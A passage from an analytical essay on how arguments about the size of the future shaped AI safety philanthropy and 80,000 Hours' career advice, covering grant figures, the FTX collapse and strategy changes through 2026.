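Cotra gave 80,000 Hours an example that separates account (A) from account (B). She said that if AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons turned out to pose no great danger, and the biggest known threat was a one-in-ten-million chance of an asteroid killing everyone, it would feel unfair for the longtermist side to keep a third of the money. Someone moved by the stakes alone would want to keep it as long as money could still lower the risk, because with 10²⁴ lives ahead, the expected loss would still be 10¹⁷ lives. Cotra knew of no colleague who argued for giving everything to the cause with the largest stakes. She guessed that the shares her most and least longtermist colleagues would give to longtermist work differed by no more than about a factor of two.

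Account (C) has trouble explaining some of Cotra's research, because a funder for which the far future was only a label would have had no use for it. To help decide how much weight the long-term future should get, Cotra looked into how many stars there are, how fast spacecraft could go and how much they could carry. She wanted to know whether civilisation could become both vast and safe, since surviving this century achieves much less if every later century is just as dangerous. She concluded that the most defensible route was to send computers running human minds, because living people would need huge ships and suitable planets.

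(B) therefore fits the written reasons best, but the size of the future seems to have mattered more for the scale of the funding than for the decision to begin it. Karnofsky made AI a priority in May 2016, before Open Philanthropy had worked out how to weigh the long term against other goals, citing a 10% forecast, a shortage of funders and a list of problems researchers could start on. The trillion appeared in 2018, when the question was what share of a fortune should go to such causes. Bostrom still had some indirect influence on the decision to begin, because the people who brought AI to Karnofsky's attention had presented work on it as a way to reduce existential risk.

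Forecasts also mattered to the size of the budget. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that when Open Philanthropy was planning its expansion in 2018 and early 2019, the most urgent empirical question that could affect the budget seemed to be when transformative AI would arrive. She later wrote a long report about it. The question would have been much less urgent if the stakes alone had been enough to set the budget.

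All of these reasons come from staff, who wrote for the public and often for readers already sympathetic to effective altruism. The 2018 update left the final division of the money to Good Ventures' funders, Moskovitz and Tuna. They could have accepted Karnofsky's recommendations because they found the argument about future generations convincing, because they feared harm from AI within their own lifetimes, or because they trusted him.

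## What the grant records show

Moskovitz and Tuna have published far less about their reasons than their staff have, but grant records show when their money moved and where it went. Under account (A), AI safety's share should have been large from the start, whereas under (B) it should have grown as powerful AI came to seem closer. Some of the growth may simply reflect higher share prices, because donors give more when they are richer.

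### The first decade

In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute asked researchers for proposals on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk had put up $10 million, and the institute planned to award about $6 million of it in the first round, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Open Philanthropy added a little over $1 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced awards of about $7 million to 37 research teams. So most of the money in the field's first large grant programme came from Musk, who wasn't one of effective altruism's regular donors.

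Open Philanthropy made its first very large AI grant in March 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and Karnofsky joined the board. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and less from the work the money paid for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and early analysis of policy problems.

The funder gave several reasons for making this grant so much larger than its others. It was willing to spend a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large impact. It thought that the cause would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on safety. OpenAI also had other sources of money, so it wouldn't depend on one donor. None of these reasons involves the number of people who might live in the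 future, although a donor motivated by that number could have accepted all of them. MIRI had been arguing for this work for over a decade. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a grant to it that October of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received.

Personal ties may have mattered too. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Under account (C), the stakes were mostly a label, and people's real motives included trust in colleagues. It is hard to tell what the board seat achieved. A participant in a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, credited Karnofsky with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but thought it was hard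 to know what would have happened without him.

For the following years, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* takes its figures from the funders' own databases. Open Philanthropy gave away about $2.8 billion from 2017 until roughly the end of 2023. About $336 million of that, or 12%, went to AI safety, an average of a little under $50 million a year. Its AI safety funding in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, was close to that average at $46 million. In 2024 it was $63.6 million.

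The second-largest donor in this period was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023 and $13.2 million in 2024. Changes in the arguments cannot explain this drop.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, is informative despite its small size because its remit was longtermist throughout. About half of the $20 million it gave in roughly its first six years went to AI safety. The share was about two-thirds in 2023 and three-quarters in 2024 ($4 million of $5.4 million). Its managers' beliefs about the size of the future presumably didn't change much over those years, so the shift towards AI was probably a response to progress in AI. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's money in 2022, so the two funders' spending partly overlaps.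 EA Funds, the fund's parent, has since launched a separate Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team.

### The jump in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's AI giving increased dramatically in 2026, although in March Alexander Berger, by then sole chief executive, had warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it might not. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which Coefficient Giving published in September, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than all its AI safety grants from 2017 to about 2023 combined. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving.

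There are three different figures for the same funder in 2024. Berger's letter gives $46 million, for technical safety research only. The outside count gives $63.6 million. The funder's own figure of $168 million covers technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people. For 2025, the figures are $157 million for technical research, $351 million for the wider category, and about $400 million for the 226 public grants of the two funds that pay for most of the AI work. One of those funds also pays for work on other catastrophic risks, and the $400 million leaves out grants that aren't public. Between 2024 and 2025, the wider category roughly doubled and technical research more than tripled. Comparing $63.6 million with $400 million would wrongly suggest sixfold growth. Outside counts have become harder to make since the funder changed its name. Coefficient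 Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that each fund now displays its own featured grants in place of one central database.

Other funders have grown as well, although most of the figures for 2026 are extrapolations.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M (own total) or about $400M (public grants) | over $1B | Its own statement in September |
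| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | perhaps $350M | The total on its website rose by $177M between the end of 2025 and June 2026; the estimate doubles that |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | about $250M | A guess at AI safety's share of the $1B that it plans to give to all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30M | about $100M | A plan mentioned in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35M | $20–40M | Its announced budget, most of which goes to AI |
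| Schmidt Sciences | about $10M | about $20M | A guess, because it hasn't published a total |

The rows add up to around $500 million for 2025 and $1.75 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Longview advises wealthy donors, and some of the money it directs goes to reducing nuclear risk. The estimate for Longview also assumes that the second half of the year resembles the first. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced about $130 million in grants by mid-year. It counts biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as part of its AI work, so its $250 million isn't directly comparable with Tallinn's money.

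Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for its own increase: many experts had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and it expected a wave of new donors and wanted organisations to be ready for them. It also found that staff time limited its grants more than money did.

### Did half the money go to the long term?

In 2018 Karnofsky expected to recommend that at least half of the available capital go to longtermist work, but its share of grants stayed below half for years. In 2019 donors connected with effective altruism gave about $185 million (44% of the total) to global health and about $116 million (roughly 28%) to longtermist causes. *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally, puts global health at about 63% of the $2.6 billion in grants recorded since 2012. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion, about two-fifths of it to AI ($351 million)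 and biosecurity ($65 million).

The funder may still have been following its plan, because Karnofsky was dividing its capital rather than its annual budget. A funder can reserve half its fortune for the long term and still spend most of each year's budget on malaria. But a donor who holds money back for the long term is betting that better opportunities will come before it's too late to use them, and shorter forecasts for AI make that bet look worse.

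The shares also depend on what counts as long-term. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* includes only Open Philanthropy's grants for AI, pandemics and related science. That leaves out money for student groups, courses and conferences, much of which the funder gave in the hope that people would go on to work on AI. It includes pandemic preparedness, which a donor who cares only about people alive today might also fund. Tallies of philanthropic grants also leave out spending on safety teams inside AI companies. The funding overview estimates this at about $32 million a year, multiplying the number of safety staff at four companies by an average salary and doubling the result to cover overheads. A rougher estimate in the same post puts universities' contribution to AI safety at about the same level as effective altruism's.

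Coefficient Giving began with $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 and raised it to $1 billion in July. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) then brought the three-year total to $4.5 billion. For the $1 billion to be the 10% that Karnofsky had in mind for "straightforward charity" in 2018, the funder would have to give away $10 billion in 2026. AI and biosecurity together will probably receive somewhat more than GiveWell this year, but the budget also covers farm animals, housing, science and economic growth, so the long-term share is unlikely to be much above half.

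Reid's reasons for the increase are nearly the same as those for AI. The funder expects more donors later, organisations need time to grow, and Moskovitz and Tuna want to spend faster. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the couple were approaching a "spend-down rate", at which a foundation gives away its money faster than investments replace it.

### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund to support projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, whose thesis had made a systematic case for prioritizing the far future, left Open Philanthropy to run it, and William MacAskill advised it. The fund is the closest thing to an experiment in this history, because no other funder of that size was so closely tied to the astronomical-stakes argument.

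By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million. About $20 million of that went to AI safety, according to the funding overview, rising to about $32 million by August. The June figure is 15% of the total, so even this fund gave most of its money to other areas, including pandemics, forecasting and effective altruism itself. In September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the risk from AI. At the time, it estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AI as capable as humans arrived by 2070. A fund that would have backed AI safety at any probability, as account (A) supposes, would have had little reason to pay for such arguments.

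Bankman-Fried himself was closer to (A). In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and whether he would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said yes, with one caveat that would also concern a reader of "Astronomical Waste". If the new Earth were in the same universe, people might have settled it eventually anyway, so winning wouldn't double the value.

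Starting from one Earth, the game goes like this.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round is won | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10²⁹ | about 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so someone who maximises expected value and sets no ceiling on value never has a reason to stop. A player who never stops loses everything with probability one. Cowen objected that this led to nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

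Gamblers usually protect themselves by treating each doubling of their wealth as equally valuable. Someone who does this and can bet at even odds with a 51% chance of winning should stake 2% of their money, the fraction *f* that maximises 0.51 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.49 ln(1 − *f*). In 2020 Bankman-Fried rejected this approach for himself because he thought the good he could do grew almost in proportion to his wealth.

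For a donor to AI safety, the good done probably didn't grow in proportion to the money spent. If ten times the money does about twice the good, as Karnofsky had guessed, doubling the money does only about 1.23 times the good. Staking everything on a 51% chance of doubling it would then reduce the expected good by more than a third, to 0.63 of what the original money would do. Expected-value reasoning therefore recommends gambling a field's budget on a nearly even bet only when value keeps growing in proportion to the stakes, as it might with whole Earths.

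### The fraud, and what the philosophy had to do with it

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had allowed his trading firm, Alameda Research, to take billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

Unlike betting one's own money, taking other people's deposits is theft, and Bostrom's four premises do not justify it. One would also have to assume that people's rights carry no weight of their own against good outcomes and that the theft could be expected to turn out well. MacAskill condemned the fraud and pointed to earlier warnings by longtermists, including his own, against doing harm for the greater good.

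But the philosophy can't be dismissed either. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and didn't think that rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. Her testimony calls for some caution because she was cooperating with prosecutors, but it is consistent with what he had told Cowen. His views most plausibly made him more willing to risk ruin and may have helped him excuse the lying and stealing, though many people have misused customers' money without any theory about the far future.

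### When the money disappeared

The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and said the fund would be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some grantees also had to return money they had already received. The bankruptcy required the return of many donations made after 11 August, so the funding overview counts the fund's grants only up to the start of that month.

Other funders became more selective. A grantmaker's "bar" is the minimum good per dollar it will accept, and it rises when there is less money for the same number of applicants. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022. When it lifted the pause in January 2023, it set a higher bar that some of its own earlier grants would not have met. Several new grantmakers also appeared. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that four of them were committing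 a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million in 2023, not all of it for AI and perhaps not all of it new money. The Future Fund had given AI safety more than three times as much in half a year.

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The danger from AI came to seem closer, other donors had just disappeared, and the potential size of the future had not changed. There was therefore more reason to fund AI safety in 2023 than a year before. Yet Open Philanthropy's grants for it stayed near their long-run average, because in the short run the amount of money available mattered more than the astronomical-stakes argument or recent events.

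The effect of FTX's collapse is somewhat harder to isolate because Moskovitz's fortune was largely in Facebook's parent company, whose shares also fell steeply in 2022. Longterm Wiki's summary of Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 mentions a 50% decline in the funder's assets followed by a recovery. Open Philanthropy would probably have raised its funding bar even if FTX had survived. It also cut global health funding, from $350 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2022 to a total of $300 million for the next three years. If the size of the future had determined the budget, the funder would have protected AI funding and made all the cuts in global health.

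### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In mid-2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several small areas that together accounted for less than 5% of its annual giving. They included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on "digital minds", meaning AI systems that might be conscious or otherwise matter morally. Moskovitz explained that, besides money, he and Tuna had limited attention and energy, and that unusual causes used up a lot of both, as well as some of their reputation.

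Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives assumes digital minds as well as the settlement of space. A donor guided by this figure would have made research on digital minds one of the last things to cut. Good Ventures stopped funding that research, partly because it took too much attention, but kept funding AI safety, which has better-known reasons in its favour.

Other donors have taken up the subject, and some do reason from the far future. Longview runs a Digital Sentience Fund. One reader of its year-end post objected that the fund would attract people who ask whether current AI systems are conscious, and said they should instead reason backwards from the self-copying spacecraft that might one day settle the universe. The fund's manager replied that the goal was indeed to make the long-term future go well, and that broad research was a good way to achieve it. So the argument still directly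 affects some grants, though these are small compared with funding for AI safety.

### Funders with other reasons

Governments, companies and general science foundations rarely mention future generations when they fund AI safety, so their choices suggest what the field might have looked like without astronomical-stakes reasoning.

Governments and other philanthropies mostly began funding AI safety late. According to the funding overview, the US National Science Foundation set aside $10 million for safety research in each of 2023 and 2024, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large systems on which products such as ChatGPT are built. That was worth more than the $111 million the overview estimates for all the main funders in 2024, although the government planned to spend it over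 more than one year. Schmidt Sciences, funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave 27 safety grants worth about $10 million in 2025, and spends more on other uses of AI in science.

Their grants resemble much of what longtermists fund. The American programme covers robustness to unfamiliar conditions, anomaly detection, and interpretability, which is the study of how a model reaches its outputs. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists tests of whether AI can help with cyberattacks, a project on whether AI agents can carry out steps towards large-scale harm, and a study of how groups of AI systems police one another. Any of these could appear on Coefficient Giving's list. Tallinn's priorities look more distinctive, since they include speed limits on AI development, off-switches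 and committees with a veto, but a person could want an off-switch without caring about the far future.

The larger difference is in timing. Before 2023, nearly all of the sustained money for this kind of safety work came from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and, briefly, FTX, all close to people who knew Bostrom's argument. Musk is the main exception. Governments and science foundations had just as much reason to fear for people alive today, and much more money, but they didn't act until AI had become impressive. That counts against (C), since people had ordinary self-interested reasons to fund this work all along, and those reasons led to little funding.

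The early grants were small, but some of the projects they funded lasted. Berger recalls that in 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a side project by people connected with Stanford that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

### Argument, progress and wealth

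Global health funding is a rough control for the 2026 boom in AI safety funding, since progress in AI gives donors no new reason to buy malaria nets. During 2026, Coefficient Giving increased that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations almost sixfold, while its AI commitments are set to grow about threefold from 2025. Rising wealth and a wish to spend it could therefore account for an increase as large as the one in AI safety. They can't explain why AI's share of an explicitly longtermist fund rose from half to three-quarters, or why Berger changed his mind. His explanation, which doesn't mention a new view of future generations, is that he had doubted whether AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed, and became less sceptical as AI kept improving faster than he expected.

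The same advances in AI that create the perceived danger now also enrich donors. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) relays Berger's model-based projection that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Only some of that would go to AI safety. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how highly investors value those companies.

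In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed as well. One person Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter much, since money for AI safety would be worth far less if AI had stalled. That is reasonable under (B), but for someone who holds (A), a stall would change very little, because the future would be just as large and there would be more time to protect it.

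## What career advisers recommended and why

80,000 Hours has been the main organisation advising people to take jobs in AI safety. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it and named it after the number of hours in an average career. Its staff believe that the problem people choose can easily matter more than how much time they give to it, so they publish a ranked list of the world's most pressing problems.

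The list isn't independent of the funders' views. 80,000 Hours relies mainly on researchers and advisers who work on effective altruism, AI and existential risk, and it gives Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, as an example. It has also surveyed "generalist advisors who share our values", according to a passage quoted in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. Agreement between the funder and the adviser about AI should therefore count for rather less than two separate judgements.

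### From malaria to AI

In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, Todd describes the organisation's history as a search for ever larger and more neglected problems. It began with global poverty in 2009. The philosopher Toby Ord showed Todd data in which the best health treatments did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. Todd now estimates that someone working on the best global health programmes can do over 100 times as much good as someone working on social problems in a rich country. The organisation next turned to factory farming, which affects around a trillion animals a year and gets far less money than global health. Then researchers at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute introduced the staff to the implications of caring about future generations. If humanity lasts another 100 million years, with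 one generation per century, a million generations are still to come. This reasoning led the organisation to existential risks, and eventually to AI.

The dates don't fit this sequence neatly. 80,000 Hours first wrote about AI on its blog in 2013, from a longtermist perspective. Its first published list, in 2014, ranked global catastrophic risks, including AI, third. AI reached the top in 2016, the year a Google DeepMind system mastered the board game Go. In 2014, Bostrom had predicted that this would take a decade. Concern for future generations seems to have brought AI to the staff's attention, and unexpectedly fast progress then helped to move it up the list. That fits account (B), in which the stakes mattered only when combined with a substantial and neglected danger. But Todd wrote this history when AI was already the organisation's main focus, and he may have made it look more orderly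 than it was.

80,000 Hours was also changing its advice on how to help, for reasons that had little to do with the far future. People associated it with "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. 80,000 Hours (2015) called this a misconception and said it now considered earning to give the best option for a smaller proportion of people. It had asked its staff what share of altruistic graduates from a good university who were open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. In *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, Hurford reported the median answer, 15%, and suggested a figure closer to 50%, if not as high as 80%. To illustrate the case for direct work, 80,000 Hours used the example of Norman Borlaug, a crop scientist whose research saved millions of lives without making him rich.

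By 2016 the career advisers at 80,000 Hours rated risks from AI over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, their lowest-rated area, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The only other areas they fully recommended were research into priorities and promoting effective altruism. Readers could take a quiz and vary the assumptions, so the staff evidently knew that other values would produce a different ranking.

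### How the ranking works

Open Philanthropy created the framework behind the list, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains how to multiply three quantities to estimate how much good one more person or dollar would do.

- Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem.
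- Solvability is the fraction of the problem that they would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it.
- Neglectedness depends on how much money or labour the problem already gets. An extra $1 million doubles the resources of a field that spends $1 million a year but makes almost no difference to one that spends $100 billion.

Scores are logarithmic, so two extra points mean ten times as much good, and a user can add the three scores instead of multiplying the underlying quantities.

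80,000 Hours took "a longtermist perspective" and looked for the issues that matter most for future generations. It accounted for future generations mainly when rating an issue's scale, using a table of equivalents to compare benefits to them with ordinary benefits. For example, curing cancer, saving 100 million years of healthy life each year, and cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% all score 12.

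A worked example shows how this affects the ranking. For AI, it uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and that $1 billion of extra spending would remove 1% of that risk. It also assumes that the world already spends $1 billion a year on the problem, which is Todd's upper estimate for AI alignment and control. For global health, the inputs are ten million cheaply preventable deaths a year, 50 healthy years lost with each, current spending of $300 billion, and a guess that doubling this spending would solve a tenth of the problem.

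AI's scale score falls from 12 to 9.8 if only people alive today count. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save 8 million of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. That adds about 8 million healthy years of life in each year that they would otherwise have been dead.

| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, counting future generations | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
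| Global health | 13.4 | 0 | 6 | 19.4 |
| AI, counting only people alive today | 9.8 | 4 | 4 | 17.8 |

An extra person does twice as much good in AI as in global health if future generations are counted, but about a sixth as much if they are not.

If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, both of AI's totals rise by two points, and AI ranks first whether or not future generations are counted. On these inputs, counting future generations changes the order only if the chance is between roughly 0.05% and 0.6%. Global health ranks first below that range, and AI ranks first above it. The range moves if the guesses about solvability change. The method also puts global health at a disadvantage because it favours narrowly defined problems; as 80,000 Hours points out, malaria alone would score better.

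The table of equivalents also gives future generations surprisingly little weight. It treats a 0.1% cut in risk as equal to 100 million healthy years annually, only about 12 times the cut's value to people alive today. If the scale score used Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, that ratio would be 12,500. With their main estimate of 10²⁴, AI's scale score would be about 38, on a scale that stops at 16. 80,000 Hours called its exchange rates "extremely uncertain" and didn't fully explain them, but the ranking is hard to reconcile with account (A), on which the size of the future is decisive.

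Neglectedness affected the recommendations at least as much as concern for future generations did. A field that spends $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness and one that spends $1 billion scores 4, so in its early days AI safety could look a hundred times more promising for this reason alone. The field's growth since then may partly explain why its claimed advantage has shrunk. In 2016, work on AI was rated over a thousand times as valuable as work on global health. In the 2026 guide, Todd uses a rougher method and suggests that it is plausibly 100 times as valuable.

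80,000 Hours also argues from neglectedness that someone who cares about a group far more than most people do should expect to find better opportunities to help it, because others haven't taken them. Future people can't vote or buy anything, so markets and governments tend to overlook them. A donor who accepts this has a reason to look for neglected long-term problems even without an estimate of how many future people there will be.

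### Would AI come first without future generations?

In the notes to its list of priorities, 80,000 Hours says that AI and biological risks would "plausibly still be our top issues" if it weren't concerned about future generations or animals but still expected transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as soon as 2030. AGI here means AI that can learn to do about as wide a range of tasks as people can. If the organisation also gave up its expectation of AGI, its focus on extreme risks and its openness to very uncertain work, global health might come first.

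That answer leaves out both animals and future generations. A reader who cares about animals but not about future generations has to compare work on AI with work on factory farming, and 80,000 Hours tends to think that people can often do more good working on factory farming than on global health. Even for someone who expects AGI soon, the choice between AI and factory farming could depend on whether they count future generations.

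Todd's 2026 guide appeals both to future generations and to people alive today. Like Parfit, he argues that a nuclear war that killed everybody would be vastly worse than one that killed 99% of people, because no later generations would follow. In discussing AI, he adds that cutting a risk to everyone by one percentage point is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives "even without considering future generations". Nobody can achieve a cut of that size alone, but the case for working on AI safety no longer depends on accepting the argument about future generations.

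### The change of strategy in 2025

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new work on helping people make the transition to AGI safe. It had ranked AI at the top of its list for nine years but had continued to research and promote careers in other fields. It gave three main reasons for narrowing its focus: AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before; the risks were large; and few people were working to reduce them. It added that people could still influence the laws and norms for AI, because governments and companies hadn't yet settled them.

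The practical changes affected some programmes more than others. The organisation kept its old articles and podcasts online, went ahead with a new edition of its general career guide, and continued to list jobs in other fields, though with a higher bar. It told readers to assume that it wouldn't publish new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, though it set no percentage for the share of new content about AI. Biosecurity still qualified where AI made the danger worse. Advisers would continue to talk to people considering other top problems, including animal welfare, but applicants who weren't mainly interested in AI would face a higher bar.

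In June, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country or more, to its main list of problems (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). Staff thought this problem might deserve extra people even more than the danger of AI itself taking over, because so few were working on it. They also removed "meta" problems, including building effective altruism and research into priorities, which were two of the three areas that 80,000 Hours had fully recommended in 2016. They still considered this work valuable.

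80,000 Hours later lengthened the forecast that prompted its new strategy. In the version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that has been on its website since early 2026, it replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade". It explained that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than even odds. It kept the strategy, since a delay of a few years matters little if the work is still neglected and the danger still fairly close. A long delay would matter more. In June 2025, staff had conceded that factory farming or global health might be more promising if progress stalled or the risks proved lower than they thought.

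Future generations have a modest place in the announcement. 80,000 Hours described its goal as doing the most good "over the long term", and its website listed concern for future generations among its "more niche ideas" that remained useful. They are more prominent in its current strategy, which counts improving their prospects "among the most morally important things we can do" and treats this as one of the foundations for choosing causes (80,000 Hours, 2026). The organisation also says that it doesn't take expected-value calculations literally and that it avoids violating common-sense moral constraints. It gives separate, empirical reasons for choosing AI: rapid progress, the possible scale of the harm, a workforce of only a few thousand, and the chance to shape institutions early. It says its priorities would change if these reasons turned out to be wrong.

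At least some of the people who run the organisation still hold the stronger view. Arden Koehler, who leads its web programme, lists "Astronomical Waste" among the works that influenced her. She thinks that a reason to expect an action to improve the long-run future is usually an overriding reason to prefer it. Account (C), which treats longtermism as a label for something else, therefore doesn't fit her.

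### Should a general adviser bet on one cause?

Many members of the movement disliked the change, including some who agreed about AI. Rocky, a commenter on the original announcement, found the new direction valuable but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it through a separate organisation. Rocky argued that smaller projects couldn't quickly replace the trust and search-engine rankings 80,000 Hours had built over thirteen years, and that a world close to AGI would still need specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics, whether or not those specialists believed AGI was near.

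A staff member replied that the organisation had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it still had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, and the site didn't convey how urgent the staff thought AI was. Focusing on AI might lose some of the traditional audience, while staying broad might fail to reach new people or to tell readers what the staff really thought. The reply answers the charge of carelessness better than it answers Rocky's objection, because an organisation can be frank about its top priority and still help people who choose another.

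Another critic worked on AI full-time and was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, but still thought that the movement's central organisations shouldn't commit themselves entirely to existential risk. The critic argued that putting existential risk above every other cause seems to require longtermism, and perhaps fanaticism in the decision-theoretic sense. An organisation that attracts people through a general wish to do good should therefore give some weight to causes that don't depend on such views. Other commenters objected that nobody needs a theory about the far future to want to avoid being killed by AI. The critic's defenders agreed that fear of death is a reason to care about AI risk, but replied that it doesn't show that an extra dollar or worker does more good there than in work against factory farming.

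Staff replied that the risks from AI were high enough to justify the priority without fanaticism, though the case might require "caring some about potential future beings". This reply concedes part of the objection and roughly matches the worked ranking. If the chance of disaster is around 1% or more, AI safety work can compete with global health even when only present lives count, but its comparison with animal welfare work remains open.

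People may disagree partly because they have different probabilities in mind. The chance of a catastrophe could be 5% while the chance that any one person prevents it is minute. By 80,000 Hours' conversion, one more person working on a problem with a total score of 20, such as AI in the worked example, cuts existential risk by one in a billion. That saves eight present lives in expectation, which is an excellent result for one person, but that person will almost certainly not affect whether humanity survives. A voter in a national election is in a similar position, and few people would call voting fanatical. The worry about fanaticism is more serious if the work is worthwhile only because the one-in-a-billion chance is multiplied by trillions of future lives.

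Koehler responded to a different complaint, that 80,000 Hours had declared the search for the best cause finished. She said that helping AGI go well was a "proxy for the good", as career changes had been before, and that staff still had to decide what would actually help. The chief executive had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including human coups, loss of control and the rights of digital minds. One question was whether humanity must settle the rights of AI systems before they become very powerful, because early mistakes might last. Long-term reasoning still affects the advice on which AI problem to choose, even where a reader could justify working on AI without it. Koehler also worried that people would take any job with "AI safety" in its name without asking whether it did any good.

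### The advice in 2026

As of 2026, the top three problems in the career guide are loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics, which Todd considers nearly tied. He adds that the right person might do even more good by working on a newer problem, such as the moral status of digital minds or the gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over the economy. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change rank lower.

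Todd's book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, came out in May 2026. In an interview that month with Zershaaneh Qureshi, he described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades. He took the 2029 scenario seriously because forecasters he trusted gave a 10% chance that AI would begin automating AI research during 2026, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60%. But he didn't think everyone should plan for the earliest date, since people at different career stages can reasonably bet on different scenarios even if they agree on the odds. A senior government official already has influence and may do the most good by using it now, whereas a new graduate may gain more from a few years of training.

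Todd also wanted to correct the impression that AI safety needs only technical researchers. Organisations in the field had told 80,000 Hours that they were short of people for operations, which includes management, accounting and hiring. Todd considered communications and policy major bottlenecks too. He thought many people could move into such roles within months by reading a short list of essential works, taking a course, talking to potential employers and completing a project to show them. Those who stayed in their jobs could donate, correct misconceptions about AI or help build political support for a pause.

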